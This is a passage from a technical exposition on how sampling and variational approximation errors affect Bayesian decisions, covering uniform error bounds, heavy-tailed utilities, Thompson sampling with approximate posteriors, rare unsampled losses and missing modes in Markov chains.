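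### VC-type classes and Rademacher complexity

Two standard measures make precise how varied a function class is. One uses covering numbers again, but for utilities instead of actions. The distance between two utilities is now their root-mean-square difference under some distribution Q for θ. Bertail and Portier call a class of utilities bounded by 1 VC-type, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, if there are constants C and v such that, for every Q and every r between 0 and 1,

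covering number at radius r ≤ C r^(−v)

The constant v acts as a dimension. The logarithm of the covering number replaces ln N in a union bound, and it is at most ln C + v ln(1/r), which grows linearly in v. The thresholds on one unknown satisfy the condition with C = v = 2, although there are infinitely many of them. (The formal definition requires a larger C, but the condition still holds when C is increased.) If utilities change gradually with an action consisting of m numbers, v is about m. The bets on binary digits are not VC-type, because under the uniform distribution any two of them are 0.71 apart. No ball of radius 0.3 contains two of them, so covering them all takes infinitely many balls.

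The other measure is Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the utilities can fit random noise. Toss a fair coin for each draw, and let sᵢ be +1 or −1 accordingly. Then

R = E[ max |Σ sᵢ u(a, θᵢ)| ], summing over i = 1, …, n, with the maximum over all a in A

For a single utility between 0 and 1, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so R is at most √n. If all utilities between 0 and 1 are available, one of them is 1 wherever the coin gave +1 and 0 elsewhere, so R is about n/2.

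Rademacher complexity bounds the uniform error by way of an imaginary second set of n independent draws. U(a) is the expected average over this second set, so the largest error is on average no greater than the largest difference between the two averages. Swapping a draw with its counterpart in the other set does not change the probabilities, so one can attach a random sign to each pair. Separating the two sets again gives

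E[ max |Û(a) − U(a)| ] ≤ 2R/n

For all utilities between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is about 1, which is the actual error. For VC-type classes, Bertail and Portier quote a theorem by Giné and Guillou. If the utilities are bounded by 1 and have a mean square of at most σ², then

R ≤ M · [ v ln(C/σ) + √( v n σ² ln(C/σ) ) ]

where M is a universal constant. The uniform error therefore shrinks like √(v/n), and classes with a small σ have smaller errors. The theorem does not give a value for M, so it shows how the number of draws must grow but not what the number is.

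### A uniform bound for random-walk Metropolis–Hastings

These results assume independent draws. Bertail and Portier extend them to Markov chains. They divide the run into independent blocks, as Łatuszyński and colleagues do, and treat the sum of the utilities over each block as a single observation. A long block can have a very large sum, so they bound the contributions of short and long blocks separately. They also prove that the block sums have covering numbers similar to those of the original utilities.

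For random-walk Metropolis–Hastings, the version of Markov chain Monte Carlo that proposes a random move from the current point, their result is

E[ max |Û(a) − U(a)| ] ≤ D · √( max(1, ln ln n) / n )

Dependence worsens the bound only through the constant D and the factor ln ln n, which grows slowly, from 2.2 at ten thousand steps to 3.0 at a billion. Apart from the constant, one run estimates an infinite VC-type class almost as well as independent draws would.

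The theorem requires the utilities to be bounded and VC-type. The posterior density must also be bounded, and positive only on a bounded convex region, which rules out a normal posterior unless the user cuts off its tails. The proposal density must exceed some fixed positive value everywhere within a certain distance of the current point. Bertail and Portier note that earlier work on chains without bounded support would allow a similar argument.

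This bound is hard to convert into a number of steps. D depends on how long the blocks last, and the version of the bound that holds with probability 1 − δ contains another constant, K, which Bertail and Portier describe as difficult to obtain. In their proof, the chain crosses the region by many short moves, and the guaranteed probability shrinks with every move, so the provable constant can be extremely poor when the region is wide compared with the proposals. The union bound is less elegant, but it gives an explicit number of steps for a finite list of actions and a chain with a known λ.

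### Heavy-tailed utilities

If utilities are unbounded, an optimizer may be able to exploit a single draw. Bartl and Mendelson (2026), in *Uniform Mean Estimation via Generic Chaining*, give an example where this happens even with a normal posterior. Let θ consist of 10,000 independent standard normal unknowns, let each action be a direction z of length 1, and let its utility be |θ·z|³, the cubed size of θ's component in that direction. Every action has the same expected utility, about 1.6. For a direction fixed in advance, 10,000 draws estimate this expected utility with a standard error of 0.035. But if the optimizer picks the direction of the first draw, that draw alone has a utility of about 1,000,000 and adds about 100 to the average.

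With heavy tails, even a finite list of actions requires many draws. If the user knows only that each utility has a standard deviation of at most σ, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of an error above ε to σ²/(nε²). Summing this bound over N actions and setting the total equal to δ gives n = Nσ²/(δε²), which grows linearly with N. For σ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives 50,000 draws for one action and 50 billion for a million actions.

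A different estimator brings the logarithm back. The median-of-means method divides the draws into k batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. If each batch has 4σ²/ε² draws, its average is off by more than ε with probability at most 1/4. The median can be off by more than ε only if at least half of the batches are, and by Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most exp(−k/8). With k = 8 ln(N/δ) batches, the union bound gives

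n = 32 (σ²/ε²) ln(N/δ)

This is about 240,000 draws for one action and 1.3 million for a million actions, compared with 50 billion for the plain average. But the method requires an upper bound on σ, which the user cannot get from the draws if they miss a rare large loss. The median of several concave functions is also usually not concave, so a portfolio problem that was easy to optimize may become hard.

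For infinite classes, a survey, *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), divides the uniform error of median-of-means into the error for the worst single function and a term that depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, do not even require a finite variance. They assume that the average of |u(a, θ) − U(a)|^p is at most V for every action, for some p between 1 and 2. Up to constants, the number of draws is then

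n ≈ (V/ε^p)^(1/(p−1)) · [ ln N(ε) + ln(1/δ) ]

where N(ε) is a kind of covering number that only has to work for most of the batches. For p = 2, the first factor grows like 1/ε² as before. For p = 1.5 it grows like 1/ε³, and for p = 1.1 like 1/ε¹¹, so a very heavy tail can cost far more than a large set of actions.

The constants in their theorem are too large for choosing a sample size in practice. It requires at least 7,000 batches, and with p = 2, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, each batch needs 256 million draws. That is 1.8 trillion draws in total, compared with 1.3 million from the simple argument for a million actions. The theorem does show that a uniform guarantee is possible for infinite classes with such heavy tails.

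Bartl and Mendelson construct an estimator whose uniform error is, up to constants, as small as one could expect if the utilities had normal tails. The estimator requires some control of the fourth moments and rough prior knowledge of the distances between functions in the class. It approximates each function by members of larger and larger finite sets, estimates the small differences between successive approximations with a method such as median-of-means, and adds up these estimates. The user must first find a nearly optimal sequence of finite sets. Bartl and Mendelson concede that the procedure is "not computationally friendly", although good sequences are known for many important classes and slightly worse ones are much easier to construct.

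## Variational approximations and errors that more samples do not remove

Adding draws makes an estimate more accurate only if the draws follow the posterior, at least in the long run. In variational inference they don't, because the estimate is an expectation under the simpler distribution q instead of the posterior p:

Û(a) = ∫ u(a, θ) q(θ) dθ

If the user cannot calculate this integral, they can average the utility over draws from q, which usually take little computation to generate. More draws bring that average closer to the expectation under q, but they do not reduce the difference between that expectation and U(a).

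### The evidence lower bound

To fit q, the user wants to minimize KL(q‖p), the average of ln(q/p) under q. The posterior density contains an unknown constant, p(D), which is the overall probability of the data and which statisticians call the evidence. Substituting Bayes' rule into the divergence separates this constant from the rest:

KL(q‖p) = ln p(D) − ELBO(q)

ELBO(q) = ∫ q(θ) ln[ p(D | θ) p(θ) / q(θ) ] dθ

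The divergence is never negative, so ELBO(q) is at most ln p(D), which is why it is called the "evidence lower bound". Since p(D) does not depend on q, the q with the highest ELBO has the smallest divergence. The ELBO is an average over q, so a program can estimate it and its gradient from draws from q and improve q step by step, without sampling from the posterior.

Once the fit is finished, the error for each action is a fixed number:

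Û(a) − U(a) = ∫ u(a, θ) [q(θ) − p(θ | D)] dθ

The probability that this error is at most ε is therefore either 0 or 1. If a pointwise guarantee holds for every action, the uniform guarantee also holds, however many actions there are. But optimization still favours actions whose values are overestimated under q, and these overestimates do not average out over repeated runs. The standard error of an average over draws from q does not indicate how large they are.

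An approximate likelihood causes the same kind of error. When an engineer replaces a slow simulation of the power plant with a fast one, even a perfect sampler will draw from the wrong posterior. If the log-likelihood is never off by more than η, the error in the posterior expectation of any utility between 0 and 1 is at most η. Lie, Sullivan and Teckentrup (2019), in *Error bounds for some approximate posterior measures in Bayesian inference*, allow larger log-likelihood errors at some parameter values. They bound the distance between the two posteriors by a constant times an average of the log-likelihood error over the prior, but the constant depends on the problem.

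### A uniform guarantee from Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a uniform guarantee. If the values of every utility lie within a range of width R, then for every action

|Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ R · (total variation distance between q and p) ≤ R √( KL(q‖p) / 2 )

This bound holds for any set of actions, even when their utilities include all functions between 0 and 1, a class for which no number of draws guarantees uniform accuracy. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the square root of half the divergence is 0.1, so the error is at most 0.1 for utilities between 0 and 1, and the regret is at most 0.2. For utilities with a range of 1,000, the error bound is 100.

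In the power plant example, the exact probability of overheating was 3% and the approximate probability was 0.5%. If q has the same shape as the posterior on each side of the critical temperature, its divergence is only 0.016 nats. Pinsker's inequality then allows an error of up to 0.09. The actual error of 0.025 is much smaller, but it is enough to make the operator choose wrongly.

The divergence also does not depend on the size of the losses. It is an average under q, so regions that q leaves out add nothing to it directly. Omitting the hottest 3% of the posterior raises the divergence by −ln 0.97, or about 0.03 nats, whether a meltdown loses 1 unit of utility or 1,000. If it loses 1,000, the estimate leaves out an expected loss of 30.

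In practice the bound is usually too large to be useful. At 2 nats it equals R, the largest error possible. An inequality by Bretagnolle and Huber is tighter for large divergences, but at 2 nats it still gives 0.93R. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) cites divergences from about 1 to nearly 500 nats for different models and families of q. The values are this large partly because divergences add up over independent parts of θ. If θ has a hundred such parts and q approximates each with a divergence of 0.02 nats, the total is 2 nats and the bound is R, even though the error for an action that depends on only one part is at most 0.1R.

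The user normally doesn't know the divergence either. The ELBO shows which of two approximations is closer to the posterior, but without ln p(D) it does not show how close either is.

### Unbounded utilities and Wasserstein bounds

Pinsker's inequality gives no bound when the range of utilities is infinite. Huggins and colleagues prove that a small divergence then permits arbitrarily large errors, even in the posterior mean. Their example uses Weibull distributions, which describe positive quantities and have heavier tails the smaller their shape parameter. The exact posterior has shape k and the approximation has shape k/2. The divergence is 0.88 nats for every k, but the error in the mean grows very quickly as k falls:

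| k | Exact mean | Exact standard deviation | Mean under q | Error in exact standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 1,901 | 3,628,800 | 1,909 |

Lowering k raises every value of θ to a higher power under both distributions. This changes the mean but not the divergence, which depends only on the ratio of the two densities and so stays the same when both distributions are transformed in the same way.

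The variance can be wrong even when the divergence is smaller. If q is a standard normal distribution and p is a t-distribution with slightly more than two degrees of freedom, the divergence is below 0.12 nats. With 2.01 degrees of freedom, the exact variance is 201, while the variance of q is 1.

These examples depend on heavy tails. If p and q are both normal, the error in the mean of any linear function of θ is at most √(2·KL) times that function's posterior standard deviation. A divergence of 0.02 then limits the error to 0.2 standard deviations, although the function is unbounded.

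For the general case, Huggins and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which equals the largest error over all 1-Lipschitz utilities. If this distance is at most ε, then every utility that changes by at most L per unit of θ has an error of at most εL. This guarantee is also uniform, and it covers unbounded utilities, but not utilities that jump, such as the utility of running the power plant.

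Nobody can usually calculate the Wasserstein distance to an unknown posterior, so Huggins and colleagues bound it in steps. Let w be the ratio p(D | θ) p(θ) / q(θ). Its mean under q is p(D), and a mean square is at least the square of the mean, so ½ ln E[w²] is an upper bound on ln p(D). Twice the gap between this upper bound and the ELBO is an upper bound on D₂ = ln E[(p/q)²], another measure of how far q is from p. Finally,

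Wasserstein distance ≤ 2s √( exp(D₂) − 1 )

where s is the root-mean-square distance of θ from its mean under q. With s = 1 and D₂ = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.28. The factor s supplies the scale that the divergence lacks.

Huggins and colleagues tested a version of this bound on a standard model of treatment effects at eight schools, where the posterior's overall scale is about 10. For a first fit, the bound was 983. The means were off by only 0.10, but the error in the covariances, converted to the same scale, was 8.4. After they rewrote the model in a form that suits independent approximations, the bound fell to 15, and the errors were 0.14 for the means and 0.95 for the covariances. The bound was therefore lower for the better fit, but neither value was small enough to guarantee an error below 1. The bound is also only estimated from draws of q, and Huggins and colleagues advise against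 trusting the estimate when the importance weights vary too much, as the weights did in the first fit.

### Two correlated unknowns

The most common variational family treats all unknowns as independent, which statisticians call a factorized or mean-field approximation. Suppose the exact posterior of θ₁ and θ₂ is normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If q consists of independent normal distributions with the correct means and with variances s₁ and s₂, then

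KL(q‖p) = ½ [ (s₁ + s₂)/0.19 − 2 + ln 0.19 − ln(s₁s₂) ]

The number 0.19 is 1 − 0.9², the determinant of the exact covariance matrix. The derivative with respect to s₁ is ½(1/0.19 − 1/s₁), which is zero at s₁ = 0.19, and the same is true of s₂. The best factorized approximation therefore gives each unknown a variance of 0.19 instead of 1. This is the variance θ₁ would have if θ₂ were known.

| Quantity | Exact variance | Variance under q |
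|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 1 | 0.19 |
| θ₁ + θ₂ | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| θ₁ − θ₂ | 0.2 | 0.38 |

The approximation gives the sum a tenth of its true variance and the difference almost twice its true variance. No factorized approximation can get both right, because the sum and difference of independent unknowns have equal variances.

Now let θ₁ and θ₂ be the unexpected parts of the returns on two funds. An investor can buy both funds, buy one and bet against the other, or do nothing. The utility is the payoff minus half the squared deviation from the expected payoff, so the expected utility is the expected payoff minus half the variance:

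| Action | Expected payoff | U(a) | Û(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy both | 1.5 | −0.40 | 1.31 |
| Buy one, bet against the other | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The investor buys both funds, which is worse than doing nothing, and has a regret of 0.80. A million draws from q would still give an estimate of about 1.31. An investor who cared only about expected payoffs would lose nothing by using q, because it has the correct means.

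The regret can be much larger if the investor also chooses how much to buy. Suppose each unit of the combined position has an expected payoff of 1. With variance v per unit, the best amount is 1/v, which is 0.26 units under the exact posterior and 2.6 under q. The investor therefore buys ten times the best amount and expects a utility of 1.3, but the true expected utility is −10.5. Overestimating the variance does much less harm. If each unit of the position in the difference also has an expected payoff of 1, the investor overestimates its variance, buys about half the best amount and loses 22% of the attainable utility.

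The error also grows with the number of funds. With a hundred funds and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the true variance of the sum is 892 times the variance under the factorized approximation.

The divergence in the example with two funds is 0.83 nats, so Pinsker's inequality allows an error of up to 0.64 for utilities between 0 and 1. Some actions have errors close to this bound. Under q, a bet that θ₁ + θ₂ lies between −1 and 1 wins with probability 0.90, but the exact probability is 0.39.

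Huggins and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression with two correlated coefficients. A factorized fit had an error of 0.01 in the means but 0.73 in the standard deviations, on a posterior with an overall scale of 0.93. When they let q include correlations, both errors were 0.01 or less. But the size of a full covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of unknowns. If the matrix is too large to use, it may be possible to fit q to the particular decision instead. Plummer defines how far an approximation can move, in nats, before the action it leads to becomes unacceptable.

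### Thompson sampling with a constant error

When someone makes repeated decisions and learns from the results, an approximate posterior also affects which data they collect. Osband and colleagues used Thompson sampling in their bandit problems. At each step, the user takes the action that would be best for a single draw from the posterior, then updates the posterior with the observed reward. Researchers usually judge the method by its cumulative regret, the total shortfall in true mean reward compared with always taking the best action. Under standard conditions, regret with exact posteriors grows roughly like √T over T steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

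Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that a constant approximation error, however small, can make cumulative regret grow linearly.

The first is too much exploration. Suppose there are two actions, and at every step q moves a little posterior probability from values of θ that favor the better action to values that favor the worse one. If KL(p‖q) may be as large as ε, the user can take the worse action in at least a fraction 1 − exp(−ε) of steps, no matter how much data they have. With ε = 0.02 and a difference of 0.1 between the actions, the loss is about 0.002 per step, or 2,000 over a million steps.

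The second is too little exploration. Suppose the posterior gives a 98% probability that the second action is better, but the first is actually better. If q leaves out the other 2%, KL(q‖p) is only 0.02 nats and the user always takes the second action. If the second action's rewards carry no information about the difference between the actions, the probability stays at 98% and the divergence at 0.02, while the user loses the full difference at every step. Taking the second action may be optimal for a single decision under the exact posterior. The harm comes from never trying the first action, which exact Thompson sampling would initially do in 2% of steps.

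Phan and colleagues also show that occasional random actions fix insufficient exploration. The probability of a random action can fall towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough that the user keeps trying every action. The posterior then becomes nearly certain which action is best, and a bound on KL(q‖p) forces q to put most of its probability on the same action. For example, if the posterior probability that a bad action is best is one in a million and q gives it 10%, then KL(q‖p) is 1.06 nats, and it grows without limit as the posterior probability shrinks. KL(p‖q) stays at about 0.11 nats, so random actions do not help if only that divergence is bounded.

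In simulations with 50 actions and factorized normal approximations, random actions lowered the cumulative regret. The approximation also did much better when exact Thompson sampling had chosen which data to collect, which suggests that most of the harm came through the data. (Phan and colleagues describe their approximation as minimizing KL(p‖q), but their formula minimizes KL(q‖p). In the example with two funds, minimizing KL(p‖q) would have kept both variances at 1.)

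### Uniform control in Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a normal distribution over an unknown function, with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every point x. Updating it exactly on t observations takes about t³ operations. A sparse approximation summarizes the observations with m inducing variables and takes about m²t operations. With 10,000 observations and m = 100, this reduces the work from 10¹² operations to 10⁸.

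Vakili, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Thompson Sampling using Sparse Gaussian Process Models*, require the approximate mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃ to satisfy two conditions at every x:

|μ̃(x) − μ(x)| ≤ c σ(x)

σ(x)/b − ε ≤ σ̃(x) ≤ b σ(x) + ε

where b is at least 1. If ε = 0, their bound on cumulative regret grows at the same rate as for the exact process, with a larger constant. Otherwise it has an extra term that grows at least in proportion to εT. Errors in proportion to σ(x) are tolerable because they shrink as the user learns about x, whereas an additive error remains.

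These conditions exclude both failures that Phan and colleagues describe. In one, the approximation's standard deviation is too small, so an untried action appears to have no uncertainty, and in the other it is too large, so uncertainty remains even after plenty of data. A single limit on the divergence can permit either failure, depending on the direction of the divergence.

Vakili and colleagues also prove how many inducing variables are enough. They express the errors in terms of a quantity κ that shrinks as the user adds variables. With κ = 0.02, the approximate mean is within 0.14 standard deviations of the exact one, and the approximate standard deviation is at most 13% too low or 12% too high, apart from the additive error. For common smooth models, the number of inducing variables m can grow more slowly than the number of observations and still preserve the rate.

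In their largest experiment, they searched 2.3 million molecules for the 10% that would make the most efficient solar cells. With 2,000 inducing variables, their method found about as many of them as Thompson sampling with a Bayesian neural network. This shows that the approximation is practical, but it hardly tests the theorem, because they used a fixed number of inducing variables and left out the extra exploration that the proof requires.

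Later work extends such guarantees to other models. Oliveira (2026), in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, proves sublinear regret for nonlinear models, such as neural networks, that are retrained from a new random starting point at each step. The proof requires a finite set of actions, a single best action and a model that can represent the true function. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) gives a regret bound for a related method that optimizes the action probabilities directly. The bound depends on how far these probabilities are from the exact solution.

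### Limits on both divergences

Phan and colleagues limited the error in one direction at a time. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) limits both KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) for every action. Its method takes the action with the highest upper quantile under q instead of using a random draw. For rewards of 0 or 1, cumulative regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, even though the approximation error never vanishes. The quantile must be less extreme than in the exact method because the approximation can distort extreme quantiles too much.

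Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, prove a similar result for Thompson sampling when rewards are linear in the unknowns. They limit two divergences, one that is large where q is far below p and another that is large where q is far above p. For any finite limits, the regret bound grows at the same rate as for exact posteriors. With a limit on only one divergence, regret can again grow linearly.

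However, the constants can be enormous. The bound contains a factor 1/κ₁, where κ₁ is the probability that a draw is optimistic enough to prompt exploration. For exact normal posteriors, κ₁ is 0.16, so the factor is about 6. For the factorized approximation to two unknowns with a correlation of 0.9, the first divergence is finite only if its order, a parameter of the theorem, is below 10/9. The theorem then replaces κ₁ with a quantity smaller than κ₁¹⁰, so the factor exceeds 98 million. The bound still has the correct rate, but it is too large to be useful for any realistic number of steps.

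Actual performance can be much better. Huang, Lam and Zhang approximated a matrix inverse using only the diagonal entries in simulations with 10 actions per step, up to 20 unknowns and up to 1,000 steps, and the cumulative regret was similar to the exact method's. But they drew the actions in random directions, which probably kept the correlations between the unknowns much weaker than 0.9.

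## Actions whose losses lie where no sample fell

A variational approximation can leave out part of the posterior permanently. A sampler reaches every part in the long run, but a finite set of draws may contain none from the region where an action causes its losses. The estimate of the action's expected utility then omits those losses. When the user compares many actions, those with this error tend to have the highest estimates.

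### Counting missed events

If an event has posterior probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) for small p. With p = 1/10,000 and 50,000 draws, the event occurs five times on average, and the probability that it never occurs is about 0.7%.

Now suppose an investor can keep cash, with utility 0, or buy one of 1,000 funds. Each fund gains 1 but also loses 20,000 if its issuer collapses, which happens independently for each issuer with probability 1/10,000. The expected utility of every fund is 1 − 20,000/10,000 = −1, so the investor should keep cash. With 50,000 draws, a fund whose issuer collapses in K of them gets an estimate of 1 − 0.4K. On average about seven funds have K = 0, and at least one does in 99.9% of runs. Such a fund has an estimate of 1, the highest possible, so the investor buys one and has a regret of 1.

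This result depends on the issuers collapsing in different scenarios. If they all collapsed in the same scenarios, the draws would miss the collapse for every fund or for none, and a fund would look safe in only 0.7% of runs.

By the union bound, the probability that the draws miss at least one of N such events is at most N e^(−np). This equals δ when

n = ln(N/δ)/p

With δ = 0.05, that is 30,000 draws for one fund and about 99,000 for 1,000 funds. The table compares funds that all have an expected utility of −1 but differ in how rare and how costly the collapse is:

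| Probability of collapse | Loss | Chance that 50,000 draws miss it for one named fund | Draws needed to include a collapse of each of 1,000 funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2,000 | below 10⁻²¹ | 9,900 |
| 1/10,000 | 20,000 | 0.7% | 99,000 |
| 1/100,000 | 200,000 | 61% | 990,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 95% | 9.9 million |

In the bottom row, the estimate is usually wrong even for a fund the investor named in advance. It is still unbiased, because in the other 5% of runs it is −39 or lower.

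A single collapse among the draws is not enough to make the right choice. With 99,000 draws and one collapse, the estimate is 1 − 20,000/99,000 = 0.8, so the fund still looks better than cash. The estimate falls below zero only if the collapse is more than half as frequent in the draws as in the posterior. A Chernoff bound limits the probability of drawing too few collapses to e^(−np/8), so 8 ln(N/δ)/p draws, or 792,000, are enough for all 1,000 funds. Hoeffding's inequality would require 2.1 billion because it uses only the range of the utilities.

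Missing a region of probability p changes the expected utility by at most p times the loss there. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, missing an event of probability 1/10,000 changes it by at most 0.0001. Rare events therefore matter only when their losses are very large compared with the ordinary differences between actions.

### A three-action example

The same thing can happen with very few actions. In terms of utilities, the three-action problem of Kleywegt and Shapiro is:

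| Action | Ordinary outcome, probability k/(k+1) | Rare outcome, probability 1/(k+1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2k | −k/(k+1) |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | k | −k/(k+1) |

Doing nothing is best. If the rare outcome is missing from the draws, action A averages 1 and the optimizer picks it. If the rare outcome occurs at least once in n draws, B averages at least (k − 2(n − 1))/n, which is positive whenever n is at most k/2, so B looks better than doing nothing. Any sample of at most k/2 draws therefore leads to a wrong choice. With k = 100,000 and 50,000 draws, the optimizer picks A in 61% of runs and B in 39%. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no sample size is enough for all problems with three actions.

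Repeating the procedure does not help. Kleywegt and Shapiro suggest solving many small sample problems and comparing the candidates on a larger sample, but here doing nothing never becomes a candidate. Under their stopping rule, 50 repetitions without improvement and a uniform prior give a 95% probability that the next repetition has at most a 5.7% chance of improving on the best candidate. That conclusion would be correct here, because A and B are equally bad and no repetition can produce anything better.

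The estimated standard error doesn't reveal the problem either. If the rare outcome is missing from the sample, the estimated standard error for A is zero, as it is for running the power plant when no draw overheats. With k = 100,000 and 50,000 draws, the true standard error is 2.8. Nearly all of the variance comes from the rare outcome, so a sample without that outcome misses the variance as well as the loss. An optimizer that penalized noisy estimates would therefore favor A even more.

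### Plans that fail in unsampled scenarios

Some events make a plan impossible to carry out, which amounts to an infinite loss. Liu (2020), in *On Feasibility of Sample Average Approximation Solutions*, gives the example of a reservoir that is too small for a drought. The planner chooses its size now and allocates the water later, but no allocation can meet demand if there is too little water. A size that works in every sampled scenario looks acceptable, and if smaller reservoirs are cheaper, the optimizer will favour sizes that only just work in those scenarios.

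Chen and Luedtke (2019), in *On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse*, analyze such problems. For a finite set of actions, suppose that every unworkable action fails with probability at least p. They prove that the probability of choosing an action that is unworkable or has a regret above ε is at most

(number of unworkable actions) · e^(−np) + (number of workable actions with regret above ε) · e^(−nγ)

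If the differences in utility between workable actions have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then γ is at least ε²/(2σ²). With 1,000 actions of each kind, p = 1/10,000, σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, the second term falls to 0.05 after about 2,000 draws, but the first takes 99,000. A single failure among the draws excludes an action here, because its estimated loss is then infinite.

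For continuous actions, Chen and Luedtke quote a bound for convex problems with a known objective and a unique solution. With ten decision variables, the bound requires 2.2 million draws to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the chosen action fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They derive a larger bound for two-stage linear problems, but call it conservative and advise against using it directly.

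The structure of the constraints can reduce the number of draws needed. A reservoir works if it is at least as large as the demand, so one that covers the worst sampled drought fails only in droughts worse than all n draws. The chance that such droughts have a total probability above p is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, and 30,000 draws are enough for the whole continuum of sizes. If a plan has to satisfy m such thresholds, Liu's bound is the probability that an event of probability p occurs in fewer than m of the n draws. Ten thresholds require 157,000 draws, regardless of the number of decision variables.

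Liu also proves that in convex problems whose best actions lie strictly inside the workable region, the probability of choosing an unworkable action falls exponentially with n. In these problems, accurate estimates keep the optimizer away from the boundary. The rate depends on the problem, so the planner cannot easily use this result to choose a sample size.

If the planner wants a reservoir that never fails, sampling may require too many draws or not work at all. In an example from Chen and Luedtke, the demand is in effect the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and the sample solution is the largest demand drawn. This solution is correct only if at least one draw is all heads. With 30 tosses, it takes about 3.2 billion draws to have a 95% chance of that. In another example, demand can come arbitrarily close to a limit but never reaches it, so no finite sample produces a reservoir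 size that always works.

Chen and Luedtke propose adding a safety margin to the constraints. If the unknowns can occur in any combination, the planner can also test scenarios that combine values from different draws, such as the highest sampled demand from one city with the highest from another. When higher values always make the constraints harder to meet, the planner needs to test only the scenario with the highest sampled value of every unknown. The guarantee requires that the shortfall changes gradually with the unknowns and that some plan meets all the constraints with room to spare. The planner may also pay for a larger reservoir than necessary.

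### Markov chains and missing modes

The probability (1 − p)ⁿ holds for independent draws. In the sticky chain, only a fraction 1 − λ of the steps produce a fresh value, so the probability of missing an event is about e^(−n(1−λ)p). With λ = 0.99, a run of 50,000 steps contains about 500 fresh values and misses the collapse of a given fund 95% of the time. A run must have 9.9 million steps to include a collapse of each of the 1,000 funds.

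A chain that moves in small steps can be much worse than independent draws. Suppose the posterior for the power plant's temperature has two modes, or regions of high density: a cool one with 97% of the probability and a hot one, where the plant overheats, with 3%. At each step, a chain in the cool mode has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing to the hot one. If four chains of 10,000 steps start in the cool mode, all four will stay there in about 96% of runs. The operator then sees no risk of overheating and wrongly keeps the plant running. About 1,200 of 40,000 independent draws would come from the hot mode.

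R-hat for the temperature is close to 1 because the chains agree. R-hat for the utility of running the plant is undefined (0/0) because that utility is the same at every draw. The operator should treat an undefined value as a warning that the draws contain no information about overheating.

More starting points help only if some of them lead to the missing mode. If each start has a 3% chance of doing so, the operator needs 99 chains for a 95% chance of finding it. The 3% depends on how the operator picks the starting points and can be far from the mode's posterior probability, so the share of chains in a mode does not estimate its probability. If one of the four chains starts in the hot mode and stays there, R-hat shows that the chains disagree, but the pooled draws give an estimate of 25% for the probability of overheating.

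Tempering helps chains cross between modes. The user runs extra chains on flattened versions of the posterior, with the density raised to a power β between 0 and 1. If the density between two modes is e⁻²⁰ times that at their peaks, setting β = 0.1 increases the ratio to e⁻², or about 14%, and a chain can cross easily. The algorithm occasionally proposes swapping two chains' current values. It accepts with a probability that preserves each chain's long-run distribution, so the chain on the original posterior eventually visits both modes in the right proportions.

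Flattening can also make a mode harder to find. In d dimensions, a normal mode with weight w and width s has weight proportional to w^β · s^(d(1−β)) in the flattened distribution. If two modes have equal posterior probability but one is half as wide, then with 20 dimensions and β = 0.1 the narrow mode has 1/2¹⁸, or about 1/260,000, of the wide mode's flattened weight. The flattened chains will rarely find the narrow mode, so they will rarely pass samples from it to the original chain.

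Heavy tails cause a similar difficulty even without separate modes. Suppose θ exceeds x with probability 1/x² for large x, and a random-walk chain proposes steps of about 1. A billion independent draws would include about 1,000 values above 1,000. At θ = 1,000, however, a step outwards lowers the density by only 0.3%, so the chain accepts almost every proposal and has little tendency to return. It needs on the order of 1,000², or a million, steps to come back. Since it spends only a millionth of its time above 1,000 in the long run, it makes such a visit about once in 10¹² steps, and a run of a billion steps will probably contain none. Functions that vary only far out in the tail hardly change from one step to the next, so λ is 1 and the inequality of Fan and colleagues gives no margin for this chain.

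### When expected utility does not exist

Some combinations of utility and posterior have no finite expected utility to estimate, so more draws cannot help. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, c^(1−α)/(1−α), where c is consumption and α measures aversion to risk. For α = 2 this is −1/c, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. John Geweke pointed out in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that the existence of expected utility is then fragile.

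Expected utility is finite if ln c has a normal distribution with known mean and variance, but for α > 1 it is minus infinity if ln c has a Student-t distribution, which can look almost the same but has power-law tails. *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2012) explains that expected utility depends on an average of an exponential function of ln c, and that this average is infinite under a Student-t distribution. Even if ln c is normal, a Bayesian who doesn't know its variance and uses a standard prior will have a Student-t predictive distribution after any finite number of observations.

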